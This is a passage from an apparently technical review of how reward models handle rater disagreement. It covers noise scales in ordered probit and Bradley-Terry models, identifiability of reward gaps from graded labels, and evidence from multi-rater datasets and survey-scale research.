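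When the labels are binary, σ does not improve the fit to a 3–1 vote. A probit model reproduces 75 per cent support equally well with a gap of 0.67 and a noise scale of 1 for the difference, or with a gap of 1.35 and a noise scale of 2. Fang and colleagues object that Bradley-Terry can only shrink the gap. Adding σ also allows a larger gap with more noise, so it does little in itself to prevent large gaps.

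Modelling the noise scale σ helps only if σ is roughly correct and contested and uncontested inputs share parameters. Near an even split, a vote on a pair with twice the noise scale carries a quarter as much information about the reward gap. A model with the correct σ gives such votes less weight when it learns, say, how much raters value brevity, whereas a model with constant noise treats them like any others.

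Some disagreements may not suit a single reward. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use soft labels to train several reward functions and require the share of functions that rank A above B to match the share of raters who prefer A. With four functions, a 3–1 vote for A would mean that three functions rank A first and one ranks B first. This preserves the minority's ranking, which a single reward cannot do by shrinking the gap between A and B or increasing σ. The method needs no information about which rater gave which label.

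### A grade as an estimate of public opinion

Soft labels normally require several raters per pair. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2024) derives them from a single rater's grade instead. It assigns each grade a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie and 0.75 for "slightly better", and uses that number as the target in the Bradley-Terry loss. One rater's "slightly better" then has the same effect as a 3–1 vote, and the loss is lowest when the reward gap between the two responses is ln 3.

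Their justification rests on one assumption, which they call the wisdom of the crowd:

E[Z | x, y₁, y₂] = P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x).

The average label for a pair must equal the share of the population that prefers the first response. Individual labels can be far from that share as long as their errors cancel out. For example, if 80 per cent of people prefer the first response and raters can choose 0, 0.5 or 1, the condition holds when 40 per cent of labels are 0.5 (a tie) and 60 per cent are 1.

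Liu and colleagues prove that under this assumption, graded and binary labels have the same expected loss for any reward model, so with unlimited data, training on either gives the same result. With limited data, graded labels have the advantage of being less noisy. In the example, a binary label has a standard deviation of 0.40 and the three-level label one of 0.24. Liu and colleagues use this lower noise to prove that Rademacher complexity is never higher under graded labels than under binary ones. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, and it limits how far test loss can exceed training loss. The theorem doesn't quantify the difference in complexity between the two kinds of label.

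Liu and colleagues also tested the idea on synthetic labels. They drew the labels from a strong existing reward model's preference probabilities, so the assumption held by construction. A small Llama model scored 76.7 per cent on RewardBench when trained on binary labels and 81.0 per cent when trained on five-level labels. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, accuracy rose by less than half a point. In another experiment, they varied the proportion of ties among 32,768 training pairs. Making a quarter of them ties raised a Gemma model's accuracy on held-out pairs only from 93.6 to 94.7 per cent, but cut its log loss from 6.48 to 0.60. The model trained without ties must have been far too confident on some pairs, which barely affected its accuracy.

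These experiments show the benefit of unbiased labels, but real raters may not provide them. Suppose 60 per cent of people slightly prefer A (a label of 0.75) and 40 per cent strongly prefer B (a label of 0). The average label is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45, so the model learns to favour B although most people prefer A. The assumption that labels are unbiased fails whenever one side feels more strongly than the other, which seems likely on contested pairs.

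Averaging graded ratings into a soft label can understate the latent preference probability even when the rating thresholds are symmetric. For example, if raters follow an ordered probit with a reward gap of 1, a noise scale of 1 for the difference and thresholds at ±0.5 and ±1.5, the latent judgement favours the first response in 84 per cent of ratings. But if the five grades count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the average label is 0.73. The fitted Bradley-Terry gap is then 1.00, compared with the 1.67 implied by the latent preference probability.

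Liu and colleagues propose to tell raters that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of the population would prefer the response. That gives the label a definite meaning, but raters then have to predict other people's opinions instead of reporting their own. If raters share a mistaken idea of what other people like, averaging their ratings won't remove the error.

### High noise can hide poor learning

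A serious weakness of loss attenuation is that it treats a large error the same way whether the raters disagree or the network has not yet learned to predict their ratings.

In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the problem on a sine curve with almost no noise. A network trained on squared error fitted the curve within 100,000 updates, while one trained to predict both a mean and a variance still fitted it badly after 10 million. The second network began with roughly the best straight line and set its predicted standard deviation, σ, high enough to cover the errors. Wherever the fit improved, σ fell. Because the gradient for the mean is (μ − y)/σ², those regions came to dominate training, and the rest of the curve received less and less weight. Seitzer and colleagues call this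 "rich get richer". On another dataset, of object movements, the examples that the network treated as noise were the most important ones, because they captured the physical interactions.

Graded labels should limit the influence of well-fitted examples, which keeps growing with continuous targets. Once an ordered probit assigns a grade a probability near 1, the gradient vanishes. Badly fitted examples are still neglected, however. If raters give every correct proof a 5 and every flawed proof a 1, but the reward model cannot yet tell them apart, it will predict a mean in the middle and a large σ, as if the raters were divided over each proof. With the mean at 0, each grade's gradient with respect to the mean has magnitude 1.94 at σ = 1 but only 0.20 at σ = 5, so the model learns more slowly to tell the proofs apart even though its raters agree completely. A developer could catch the mistake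 by comparing σ with the actual spread of grades, but only if each proof has several ratings.

Seitzer and colleagues propose multiplying each example's loss by σ^(2β), treating this factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting β to 0 leaves the loss unchanged, while 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. They recommend 0.5 as a compromise.

In *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) require that adding a variance output must not make the predicted mean less accurate. They cancel the 1/σ² in the mean's gradient and stop the variance output from changing any layers it shares with the mean, which in a reward model would be the whole language model. Both changes are necessary, and together they guarantee that the mean trains exactly as it would without the variance output.

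But that guarantee also removes the supposed benefit, because if σ cannot affect the mean, it cannot reduce the effect of contested ratings on the mean. This does little harm with squared error, but in an ordinal model the equivalent fix would produce the same rewards as a constant-noise ordered probit, including the bias that Williams warns of. A partial correction such as β = 0.5 seems more suitable for rewards, although Stirn and colleagues note that its inventors never checked whether the predicted variances were calibrated.

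### Losses with no finite minimum

Flexible models can also keep lowering the loss indefinitely by letting their parameters grow. The theorem by Afsharrad and colleagues covers one such case, in which the model learns rewards and thresholds jointly. If a pair has a reward gap of 1 and its grade has thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5, the ordered logit gives that grade a probability of 24 per cent. Multiplying the gap and the thresholds by 10 leaves the pair in the same interval but raises the probability to 99 per cent. In the experiments by Afsharrad and colleagues, the thresholds kept growing when training had no penalty on their size.

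The theorem requires every label to be in the correct interval, which is impossible if the data contain two different grades for the same pair. As the multiplier increases, the loss on the minority grade grows in proportion and eventually outweighs the gain on the others. Here too, aggregating the ratings into a single label per pair removes the restraint that keeping every rater's label places on the model.

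Afsharrad and colleagues penalise the thresholds, which stops the thresholds from growing but may not stop the rewards from growing. The highest grade has no upper threshold, so if all raters call A "significantly better", a sufficiently flexible model can keep widening the reward gap. The penalty also sets the scale of the rewards, which complicates one of their results. When their ordinal model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the gap averaged 0.50, compared with 3.83 for Bradley-Terry. They take this as evidence that the ordinal model's errors are less confident. Some of the difference may only reflect scale, because dividing all of a model's gaps by seven would improve its result on this measure without changing any rankings.

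A learned noise scale σ can cause the same problem. Shrinking σ has the same effect on the probabilities as scaling up the rewards and thresholds together, so fixing the thresholds does not prevent it. Zhang and colleagues prevent it by requiring σ to be at least 0.1.

*On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) analyses the equivalent failure with continuous targets. It proves that a fully flexible model of mean and variance has no finite optimum without regularisation (penalties on complexity), and that penalising only the mean or only the variance is not enough. If the mean is regularised too little, it passes through almost every data point and the predicted noise collapses. Too much regularisation flattens the mean, and the model then explains real patterns as noise. The change from one failure to the other can be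 abrupt, repeated runs can give quite different results, and the range of penalties that avoids both failures is comparatively narrow. Wong-Toi and colleagues use separate networks for the mean and the variance, and expect that sharing layers would reduce the problem but not remove it. Graded labels are somewhat safer, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and so the loss cannot fall below zero, but the parameters can still diverge.

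On polarised pairs, the fitted gap and noise scale can both grow without limit. Suppose three raters call A much better and the fourth calls B much better. With thresholds at ±0.5 and ±1.5 and a noise scale of 1 for the difference, the best gap is about 1.20 and the average loss is 2.14. At a noise scale of 10, the best gap is 7.2 and the loss is only 0.66. The loss keeps falling as both grow because no rater chose a middle grade, which would have raised the loss at high noise. The ratio of gap to noise stays close to 0.7, so the predicted vote remains reasonable, but a developer who uses the mean alone as the reward will see a very large preference for A on a pair that divided the raters. A penalty on the size of log σ prevents this, though its strength then partly determines the size of the gap.

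## What graded labels can and cannot identify

A penalty on log σ makes training settle on one reward gap and one noise scale, even when other values would fit the labels equally well. The gap and the noise scale are identifiable only if the distribution of the labels determines them uniquely, so that a developer with unlimited raters could calculate them without a penalty. Graded labels can meet this condition if the thresholds are the same for every input, but binary votes on a pair never meet it by themselves.

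### Binary votes fix only a ratio

The share of raters who prefer response A is Φ(Δ/σ), where Δ is the reward gap and σ is the noise scale of the difference. Because this share depends only on the ratio Δ/σ, two different gaps fitted the earlier 3–1 vote equally well. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that preference probabilities don't change after adding the same constant to every mean reward, or after multiplying all means and noise scales by the same positive factor. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the noise scale in advance, so only the additive constant remains unidentified.

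Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt's rewards and noise scales can be multiplied by their own unknown factor without changing the expected votes. For example, the rewards and noise scales for a prompt asking for a poem could all be ten times larger, and the votes would look the same. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) points this out for a model in which the noise scale depends on the prompt. A single factor for the whole dataset would do little harm, because it would not change which inputs have more noise than others, but separate factors for each prompt can. When a vote is close, votes alone cannot show whether the reward gap is small or the noise is large.

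Grades can tell these apart. The two pairs below split a binary vote in the same way, but with thresholds at ±0.5 and ±1.5 they produce different grades:

| Reward gap | Noise scale of the difference | Prefer A in a binary vote | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 16% | 34% | 34% | 14% | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 69% | 40% | 20% | 17% | 12% | 11% |

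The difference depends entirely on the shared thresholds, and would vanish if raters doubled theirs for the noisier pair.

### Counting grades against unknowns

With K grades, an input has K − 1 free probabilities, because the last one follows from the others. The model has to explain them with two unknowns, μ and σ. Applying the inverse of Φ to the formula for the grade probabilities shows how this works:

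Φ⁻¹(P(grade ≤ k)) = (τₖ − μ) / σ.

These values lie on a straight line when plotted against the thresholds, with slope 1/σ and a zero crossing at μ. Two grades give only one point, and infinitely many lines pass through it. Three grades give two points, which determine the line if the developer knows the thresholds. Five grades give four points, and if those don't lie on a straight line, the model is wrong.

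Suppose half the raters call a pair a tie, 15 per cent slightly prefer each side and 10 per cent strongly prefer each side. With thresholds at ±0.5 and ±1.5, the share of ties implies a noise scale σ of 0.74, but the distance between the inner and outer thresholds implies 1.65, so no single σ fits both. Raters who choose a tie whenever they are undecided could produce this pattern.

If the developer also has to learn the thresholds, the count changes. N inputs have N(K − 1) free probabilities. The unknowns are N means, N noise scales and K − 1 thresholds, less the two that convention fixes. The surplus of probabilities over unknowns is

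N(K − 1) − 2N − (K − 3) = (N − 1)(K − 3).

With two grades, the model has more free parameters than there are free probabilities, and the excess is one noise scale for every input after the first. With three grades, the two counts are equal however many inputs there are, so the model fits any data perfectly and cannot be tested. With five grades and 1,000 inputs, there are 1,998 more free probabilities than free parameters.

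Economists have used the spare probabilities to test survey data. Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, set the lowest two thresholds at 0 and 1 and estimate the rest separately for each group of respondents. If latent happiness is normally distributed and both groups use the scale in the same way, these estimates should agree. On a seven-point life satisfaction question in a British survey, the estimates differed between people with and without disabilities. Disabled respondents seemed to need much less satisfaction to choose the top grades. But the test can only reject normality and common thresholds jointly, so either assumption could be false. The same would be true if a reward model failed the test.

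The count also assumes that the developer knows the grade probabilities, but a panel of five gives only a rough estimate of them. Even exact probabilities can lead to strange rewards if most grades fall at one end of the scale. Take three grades with thresholds at 0 and 1. A polarising response that 54 per cent of raters call bad, 2 per cent middling and 44 per cent good gets a noise scale of about 20 and a mean of −1.99. A mediocre response that 54 per cent call bad, 44 per cent middling and 2 per cent good gets a noise scale of 0.51 and a mean of −0.05. The mediocre response gets the higher reward, although raising some of its middling grades to good would give it the same ratings as the polarising one. The labels identify these means only because the model assumes a normal curve and extends it far beyond the lowest threshold. Bond and Lang give the limiting case, in which nobody chooses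 the middle grade and the estimated mean falls to minus infinity.

Graded comparisons also identify only the noise in the difference between two responses, not the noise in each response. If the two judgements are independent, the difference has a variance of 2 whether the noise scales are 1 and 1 or 1.4 and 0.2. A developer with one pair per prompt therefore cannot tell whether both responses are moderately contested or only one is. Grades for all three pairs among three responses would identify each noise scale, since they give three variances for three unknowns, but not if the judgements have an unknown correlation. Grading each response on its own avoids the problem.

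### Two anchors

Fang and colleagues add grades of single responses to binary preference data. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, which they call anchors, for whether its latent judgement exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Together the anchors give a three-grade rating of bad, normal or good.

Their proof that two anchors are enough uses the same straight line. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values of Φ⁻¹ at q₁ and q₂. The model implies

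μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂.

Subtracting one equation from the other removes μ:

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1 and the latent judgement exceeds them with probabilities of 0.841 and 0.309, the corresponding standard normal quantiles are z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −0.5. Then σ = 2/1.5 = 1.33 and μ = −1 + 1.33 = 0.33. A solution always exists because, when σ is positive, the latent judgement is less likely to exceed the higher threshold. With only one threshold, there would be one equation for two unknowns.

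The proof requires the probability that a randomly chosen rater's judgement exceeds each threshold. In practice, Fang and colleagues create anchor labels by scoring each response once, with another reward model or a language model judge, and comparing the score with two quantiles of all the scores. A single score puts a response on one side of a threshold, so it gives a probability of 0 or 1, for which Φ⁻¹ is infinite. Intermediate probabilities arise only because the reward model cannot perfectly predict the labels of similar responses. The σ estimated from these anchors may therefore reflect how hard the automatic scorer is to predict, and it measures human disagreement only if the scorer's labels vary as human judgements would. Grades from several human raters per response would fit the theory better. Whether anchors improve predictions is a separate question that requires tests on held-out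 preferences.

Fang and colleagues also bound the estimation error with finite data. At best, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the number of preferences or anchors, whichever is smaller, d is the number of features and α measures how smoothly the mean and the noise vary with them. This is the standard rate for estimating an unknown smooth function, but it is very slow when d is large. With α = 2 and 4,096 language-model features, a hundred times as much data lowers the bound by about 0.2 per cent. The theorem shows that the estimates eventually converge, but it is little help in estimating how many labels a real reward model needs.

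### One comparison per prompt

Khorasani and colleagues ask whether graded comparisons can identify a separate noise scale for each prompt. They work with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The implicit reward of a response depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. In their version, each comparison has a score

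t = (Δ − m) / q,

where Δ is the reward gap in favour of the preferred response, m is a known margin that grows with the strength of the preference, and q is the prompt's scale. Without margins, multiplying all the gaps and q by the same number leaves every score unchanged.

Their theorem shows that margins remove this freedom, so that the scores determine q and every reward gap, exactly when no choice of a number h for each response makes every margin equal the difference between the two responses' numbers. If such numbers exist, replacing q with aq and every reward r with ar + (1 − a)h leaves all the scores unchanged for any positive a.

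For example, suppose raters compare three responses to one prompt and find A slightly better than B, B slightly better than C, and A much better than C, with margins of 1, 1 and 2. Assigning the values 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C reproduces these margins, so q is not identifiable. If the true q is 2 and the reward gaps are 2, 1 and 3, the scores are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The scores are the same if q is 4 and the gaps are 3, 1 and 4.

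Suppose instead that raters find A only slightly better than C, so that all three margins are 1. No numbers assigned to A, B and C can have these differences, because the steps from A to B and from B to C would add up to 2. The scale q can be identified from the scores only when the margins fail to add up in this way. With the original gaps, the scores become 0.5, 0 and 1. If we add the scores for A over B and B over C, then subtract the score for A over C, the rewards cancel and leave −1/q = −0.5, so q must be 2.

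A single comparison between two responses can never meet the condition, because we can always give the preferred response the number m and the other 0. Khorasani and colleagues found that almost all of their training data consists of such single comparisons. Of 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2, 6,764 had only one distinct pair of responses, and none met the condition. In HelpSteer3, a later dataset of the same kind, 12 of 22,756 prompts met it, excluding records that compare a response with itself. The theorem does not guarantee anything even for those 12, because it takes the scores as given, and a dataset contains only the raters' labels.

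This result is consistent with the counting argument, in which a single pair with five grades was enough, because that argument uses the pair's full distribution of grades. The distribution supplies four numbers, whereas the theorem allows one score per comparison. Many ratings of one pair could therefore identify its noise scale if the thresholds are common to all prompts. Khorasani and colleagues note that thresholds whose spacing could vary from prompt to prompt would absorb the scale again. Their training data also contain only one overall grade per pair, not the individual ratings that the counting argument needs.

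### What pooling assumes

With so few ratings per input, developers have to learn the noise scale from similar inputs. Khorasani and colleagues fit one small network that predicts q from features of the prompt. This kind of pooling assumes that responses with similar features have similar means and noise. Fang and colleagues make the assumption explicit in their theory by treating both as smooth functions of the features. The assumption is plausible for broad differences, such as those between poems and sums, but less safe for small edits, since a few extra words can settle an ambiguous request and may barely change the features.

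A developer can estimate relative noise from pooled binary votes by restricting how rewards vary. In the earlier example of corrected factual and creative answers, a developer who assumes that a correction adds the same reward in both cases can infer that the noise is twice as large for the creative prompts. The developer could not check that assumption from the votes, but could do so using graded labels with the usual thresholds. About the corrected creative answer, 40 per cent of raters would say it is much better if the assumption holds, compared with 16 per cent if the noise is equal and the correction adds half as much reward.

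*Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) shows that researchers can estimate a heteroscedastic probit without choosing a formula for σ(x). Missing features are a more serious problem, because they have the same effect as the poor learning in the proofs example and more training cannot fix them. Suppose half of a group of similar-looking responses have a mean of −1 and half have a mean of 1, all with a noise scale of 1. A model that cannot tell the two halves apart will treat the group as having a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Two ratings per response would reveal the mistake, because both would fall on the same side of zero 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if every response had a mean of 0.

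The fitting procedure can also create differences in noise that the data don't contain. Khorasani and colleagues keep each prompt's scale q between 0.5 and 2 and require the geometric mean across prompts to be 1. In one of their examples, two prompts have identical data, but equal scales are not even a local optimum, so the procedure gives them different scales. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a prompt whose responses vary more in length gets a larger q even if the margins and the rewards per token are the same. Dividing each implicit reward by the response's length removes that effect. They therefore describe the fitted q as a relative scale that may reflect annotation uncertainty, task difficulty or errors in their auxiliary models. It may still be useful in training, but a high q is not by itself evidence that raters disagree.

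### Unequal noise and the order of means

A more basic objection is that grades record order, not distance. Even if the labels identify μ and σ perfectly, the latent scale on which the judgements are normal is only one of many that fit the data. Replacing every latent judgement u with −exp(−u), and transforming the thresholds the same way, from −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 to −4.48, −1.65, −0.61 and −0.22, leaves every grade unchanged. But the new scale stretches differences between bad responses and compresses differences between good ones, which can change the order of the responses' means.

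A divisive response might have a latent judgement with a mean of 1 and a noise scale of 2, while a safe response has a mean of 0.5 and a noise scale of 0.5. The divisive response has the higher mean on the original scale. On the new scale, the mean is −exp(−μ + σ²/2), which is −2.72 for the divisive response and −0.69 for the safe one, so the order reverses. This happens because the new scale gives much more weight to low judgements, and 16 per cent of judgements of the divisive response fall below −1, compared with 0.1 per cent for the safe one.

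Bond and Lang prove that such a reversal is always possible when two normal distributions have different means and different noise scales. The two cumulative curves must cross, at 0.33 in this example, so neither response is better at every level. If the noise scales are equal, the curves never cross, and every relabelling preserves the order of the means. Homoscedastic reward models avoid the objection only by assuming equal noise.

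Bond and Lang criticised research that compares the average happiness of groups. In their ranking of 57 countries, Ghana comes fourth if happiness is normally distributed, first if it is skewed to the right and 55th if it is skewed to the left. All three distributions fit the same answers, so the data cannot identify the correct ranking.

In reply, *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?* (Chen, Oparina and colleagues, 2019) proposes comparing medians. An increasing transformation cannot change the order of medians, and the median of a normal distribution equals its mean, so a researcher can keep the estimates of a heteroscedastic ordered probit and interpret μ as a median. In the example, the divisive response has the higher median on both scales, with 1 against 0.5 on the original and −0.37 against −0.61 on the new one. Binary preferences are equally robust, since relabelling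 does not change which response a rater likes more. If the judgements are independent, 60 per cent of raters prefer the divisive response on either scale.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, defend comparing means by asking how unevenly people would have to use the scale to reverse a result. Applied to two responses, their first condition is that renumbering the grades cannot reverse the order of the averages if, at every grade below the top, the same response has a smaller share of raters at or below that grade. When this holds, they regard reversals on the latent scale as highly speculative, because these depend on unobserved differences within grades. They also cite evidence that people use response scales roughly linearly, though less so with only three options. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025),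 a systematic study of well-being research, finds that highly significant results are far more likely to survive a change of scale.

How far this reassurance extends to reward models depends on how much the noise scales differ. The new scale can be written as −exp(−cu), where a larger c means more curvature. It ranks responses by μ − cσ²/2, so c sets how heavily disagreement is penalised. When the thresholds are one unit apart, each step on the scale is worth e^c times as much as the step above it. Bond and Lang consider values of c up to 2 plausible, and at c = 2 each step is worth about 7 times as much as the next one up. Kaiser and Vendrik think people use scales much more evenly than that.

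The dispute hardly matters when a response with a mean of 1.5 and a noise scale of 1.2 is compared with one that has a mean of 0 and a noise scale of 1. Their curves cross at −7.5, where there are practically no judgements, and a reversal would require each step to be about 900 times as large as the one above. But the order of the divisive and safe responses reverses once each step is 1.31 times as large as the one above, which even someone who thinks the scale is roughly linear might accept. This pair also fails Kaiser and Vendrik's condition, because the divisive response gets more 1s and 2s as well as more 5s. Noise scales differ most for contested outputs, so the order of the means is least secure for them.

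Ranking two responses by their median rewards gives the same order under any increasing change of scale, and best-of-N sampling uses only this order. Reinforcement learning also averages rewards over many responses, and that average still depends on the scale. Suppose one language model always writes responses with a median of 0, while another writes half with a median of −1 and half with a median of 1.2. The second model has the higher average reward on the original scale (0.1 against 0) but the lower average on the −exp(−u) scale (−1.51 against −1).

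## What rating data show about where raters disagree

Raters can disagree more about some outputs than others even when the noise scale σ is constant, as the worked example with five grades showed. Evidence for the heteroscedastic model must therefore show differences in disagreement that constant noise cannot explain.

### Two datasets with several raters per pair

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally came with only merged labels, but Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual ratings. Most of the prompts come from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each with four raters. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four have a graduate degree in the relevant field and two are ordinary crowdworkers, and 26 per cent of the ratings are ties. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five raters.

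Zhang and colleagues count a pair as diverging if its raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rating was a tie or a slight preference. They found that 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Pairs with strong preferences on both sides are less common in MultiPref (11 per cent) than in HelpSteer2 (15 per cent). This may be partly because, to record a strong preference, a MultiPref rater has to call one response significantly better, whereas a HelpSteer2 rater only has to give the two responses grades two points apart.

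The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out examples with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues put back. A developer who fits a heteroscedastic model to the public version will therefore underestimate how much disagreement varies.

Zhang and colleagues measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the squared differences between raters' grades with those expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the squared differences are only 27 and 39 per cent smaller than expected by chance. Kappa averages over the whole dataset, so it cannot show whether a few pairs cause most of the disagreement.

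Nor do the shares of diverging pairs prove that the noise is unequal. Suppose the noise scale of the difference is 1.5 for every pair, with thresholds at ±0.5 and ±1.5, and four raters judge each pair. Count a pair as diverging if each response has at least one supporter and at least one preference is strong:

| Pairs | Diverging | Strong preferences on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap of 0 | 57% | 22% |
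| Reward gap of 2 | 17% | 4% |
| Half with each gap | 37% | 13% |
| MultiPref | 39% | 11% |

The mixture comes close to the MultiPref figures even though all its pairs have the same noise. A better test would be to fit both constant-noise and varying-noise models to all the individual ratings.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues also read diverging pairs to find out why raters disagreed. They developed a list of ten causes from 100 pairs per dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

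| Cause | What raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which reading of an unclear request is right | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
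| Safety | Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusals because the task seems impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes, not raters' mistakes. In one MultiPref example, the user asks for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" and gets two different nonsense poems. Careful raters could plausibly disagree about which poem is better.

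The evidence for the general claim is weaker. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompts and responses, without asking the raters. None of their ten causes is rater carelessness. The "errors" category refers to flaws in the AI's response, which some raters may have overlooked. Three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset and reached moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

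The samples are also small. A share of 20 per cent among 50 pairs has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 33 per cent, and among 100 pairs the interval is still 13 to 29 per cent. The difference in errors between the datasets could be due to chance, but the difference in safety refusals probably isn't, since some MultiPref prompts come from a collection of harmful requests.

The researchers labelled only diverging pairs, which is the most important limitation for the noise scale. Verbosity was a factor in 38 per cent of the diverging MultiPref pairs, but if responses differ just as much in length when raters agree, length does not predict where the noise is high. The ten causes are reasonable guesses about which inputs have a larger σ, but testing them would require the same labels for pairs on which raters agreed.

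### Middling quality and the ends of the scale

Raters of machine translations seem to disagree most about those of middling quality. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) analysed crowdworkers' scores for 7,200 translated sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. The lines they fitted give a standard deviation of about 16 points at an average score of 25, 33 at 50 and 7 at 90.

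Much of this pattern could come from the scale itself, and Nguyen and colleagues say they expected it because the scale has ends. In the five-grade worked case, with σ fixed at 1, the variance of the grades is 1.02 when a response's mean latent judgement is 0, but 0.20 when it is 2.5. Two raters give the same grade 27 per cent of the time in the middle of the scale and 73 per cent of the time near the top.

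The ends of the scale may not explain the whole pattern in the translation data. Suppose latent judgements have a constant standard deviation of 40 points, and raters give 0 or 100 when their judgement falls outside the scale. The scores would then have a standard deviation of about 33 at an average of 50, which matches the data, but 18 at an average of 90, where the line fitted to the data gives 7. Judgements may really be less noisy for translations that are clearly good. Raters might also compress differences near the ends of the scale, which is equivalent to wider intervals between thresholds there. Small panels would exaggerate the pattern too, because a few scores can average 90 only if nearly all of them are high.

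Arguments about subjective tasks have the same problem. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend keeping disagreement as signal when a task depends on people's beliefs and experiences. In one of their examples, raters decide whether a sentence is factual or evaluative religious speech. Kraus and Kroll expect raters to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual and that a claim about the most peaceful religions is evaluative, but to disagree about a sentence that pities some men and ends with "Bless them!" That last sentence is also the borderline case, so constant noise around a single threshold would produce the same pattern.

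A fairer test compares outputs with the same average grade. If the noise is constant and all raters share the same thresholds, the average grade determines the variance, so in the worked case any response that averages 3 must have a variance of 1.02. If poems that average 3 have a variance of 2 and summaries that average 3 have a variance of 1, the ends of the scale cannot explain the difference.

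Single outputs rarely have enough ratings for this comparison. With five ratings and a true variance of 1.02, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 0.65. Estimating the variance for each of 200 similar poems and averaging the estimates would reduce the standard error to about 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues did not make this comparison, and the noise in their simulated ratings depends only on the average score. They say in a footnote that real noise probably depends on the input as well.

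### Differences in how people use the scale

Variation in grades can also come from the raters' thresholds. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to rate clips of two simulated robots and let them choose how many grades to use. The participants used between 4 and 12 grades, and some put only one clip in a grade. They often gave different grades to clips with similar simulator scores. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people value things the simulator does not score, although inconsistent ratings could produce the same pattern.

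Eight people are too few to show how much thresholds vary in general. A fixed scale would give everyone the same number of grades, but the LLM-Rubric experiments suggest that people would still place their thresholds differently.

One set of thresholds per rater may also be too simple. Kharyal and colleagues point to health research in which people's internal standards change over time. If a rater's standards drift during a long session, a model with fixed thresholds will fit that drift as noise.

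*Rating the Raters* (2026) finds that a rater's strictness can also depend on the question. It analyzes hate-speech ratings by people and language models using Rasch models, which come from educational testing and separate a rater's strictness from the properties of each item. An added term for each rater-item pair measures whether the rater is stricter than usual on that item, which a single strictness value per rater would miss. The largest differences between language models and people suggested that the language models read severe items, such as those about violence, more literally but applied the overall hate-speech label more broadly.

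### When the same person rates twice

People also change their own answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers used only the strong ones to test their models.

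Slight preferences would be less stable than strong ones even if noise were constant, so they may be less stable simply because they are closer to zero. If a rater's settled view favours A by 0.8 times the rater's own noise, the rater chooses the same side on both occasions 67 per cent of the time. If it favours A by twice the noise, the figure is 96 per cent.

Judgements of similarity seem steadier than judgements of preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how alike two responses were on a five-point scale and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. They repeated the exact grade in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning. Repeating an exact grade is harder than choosing the same side twice, so people may be surer about how alike two answers are than about which they prefer, but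 both studies are too small to settle this.

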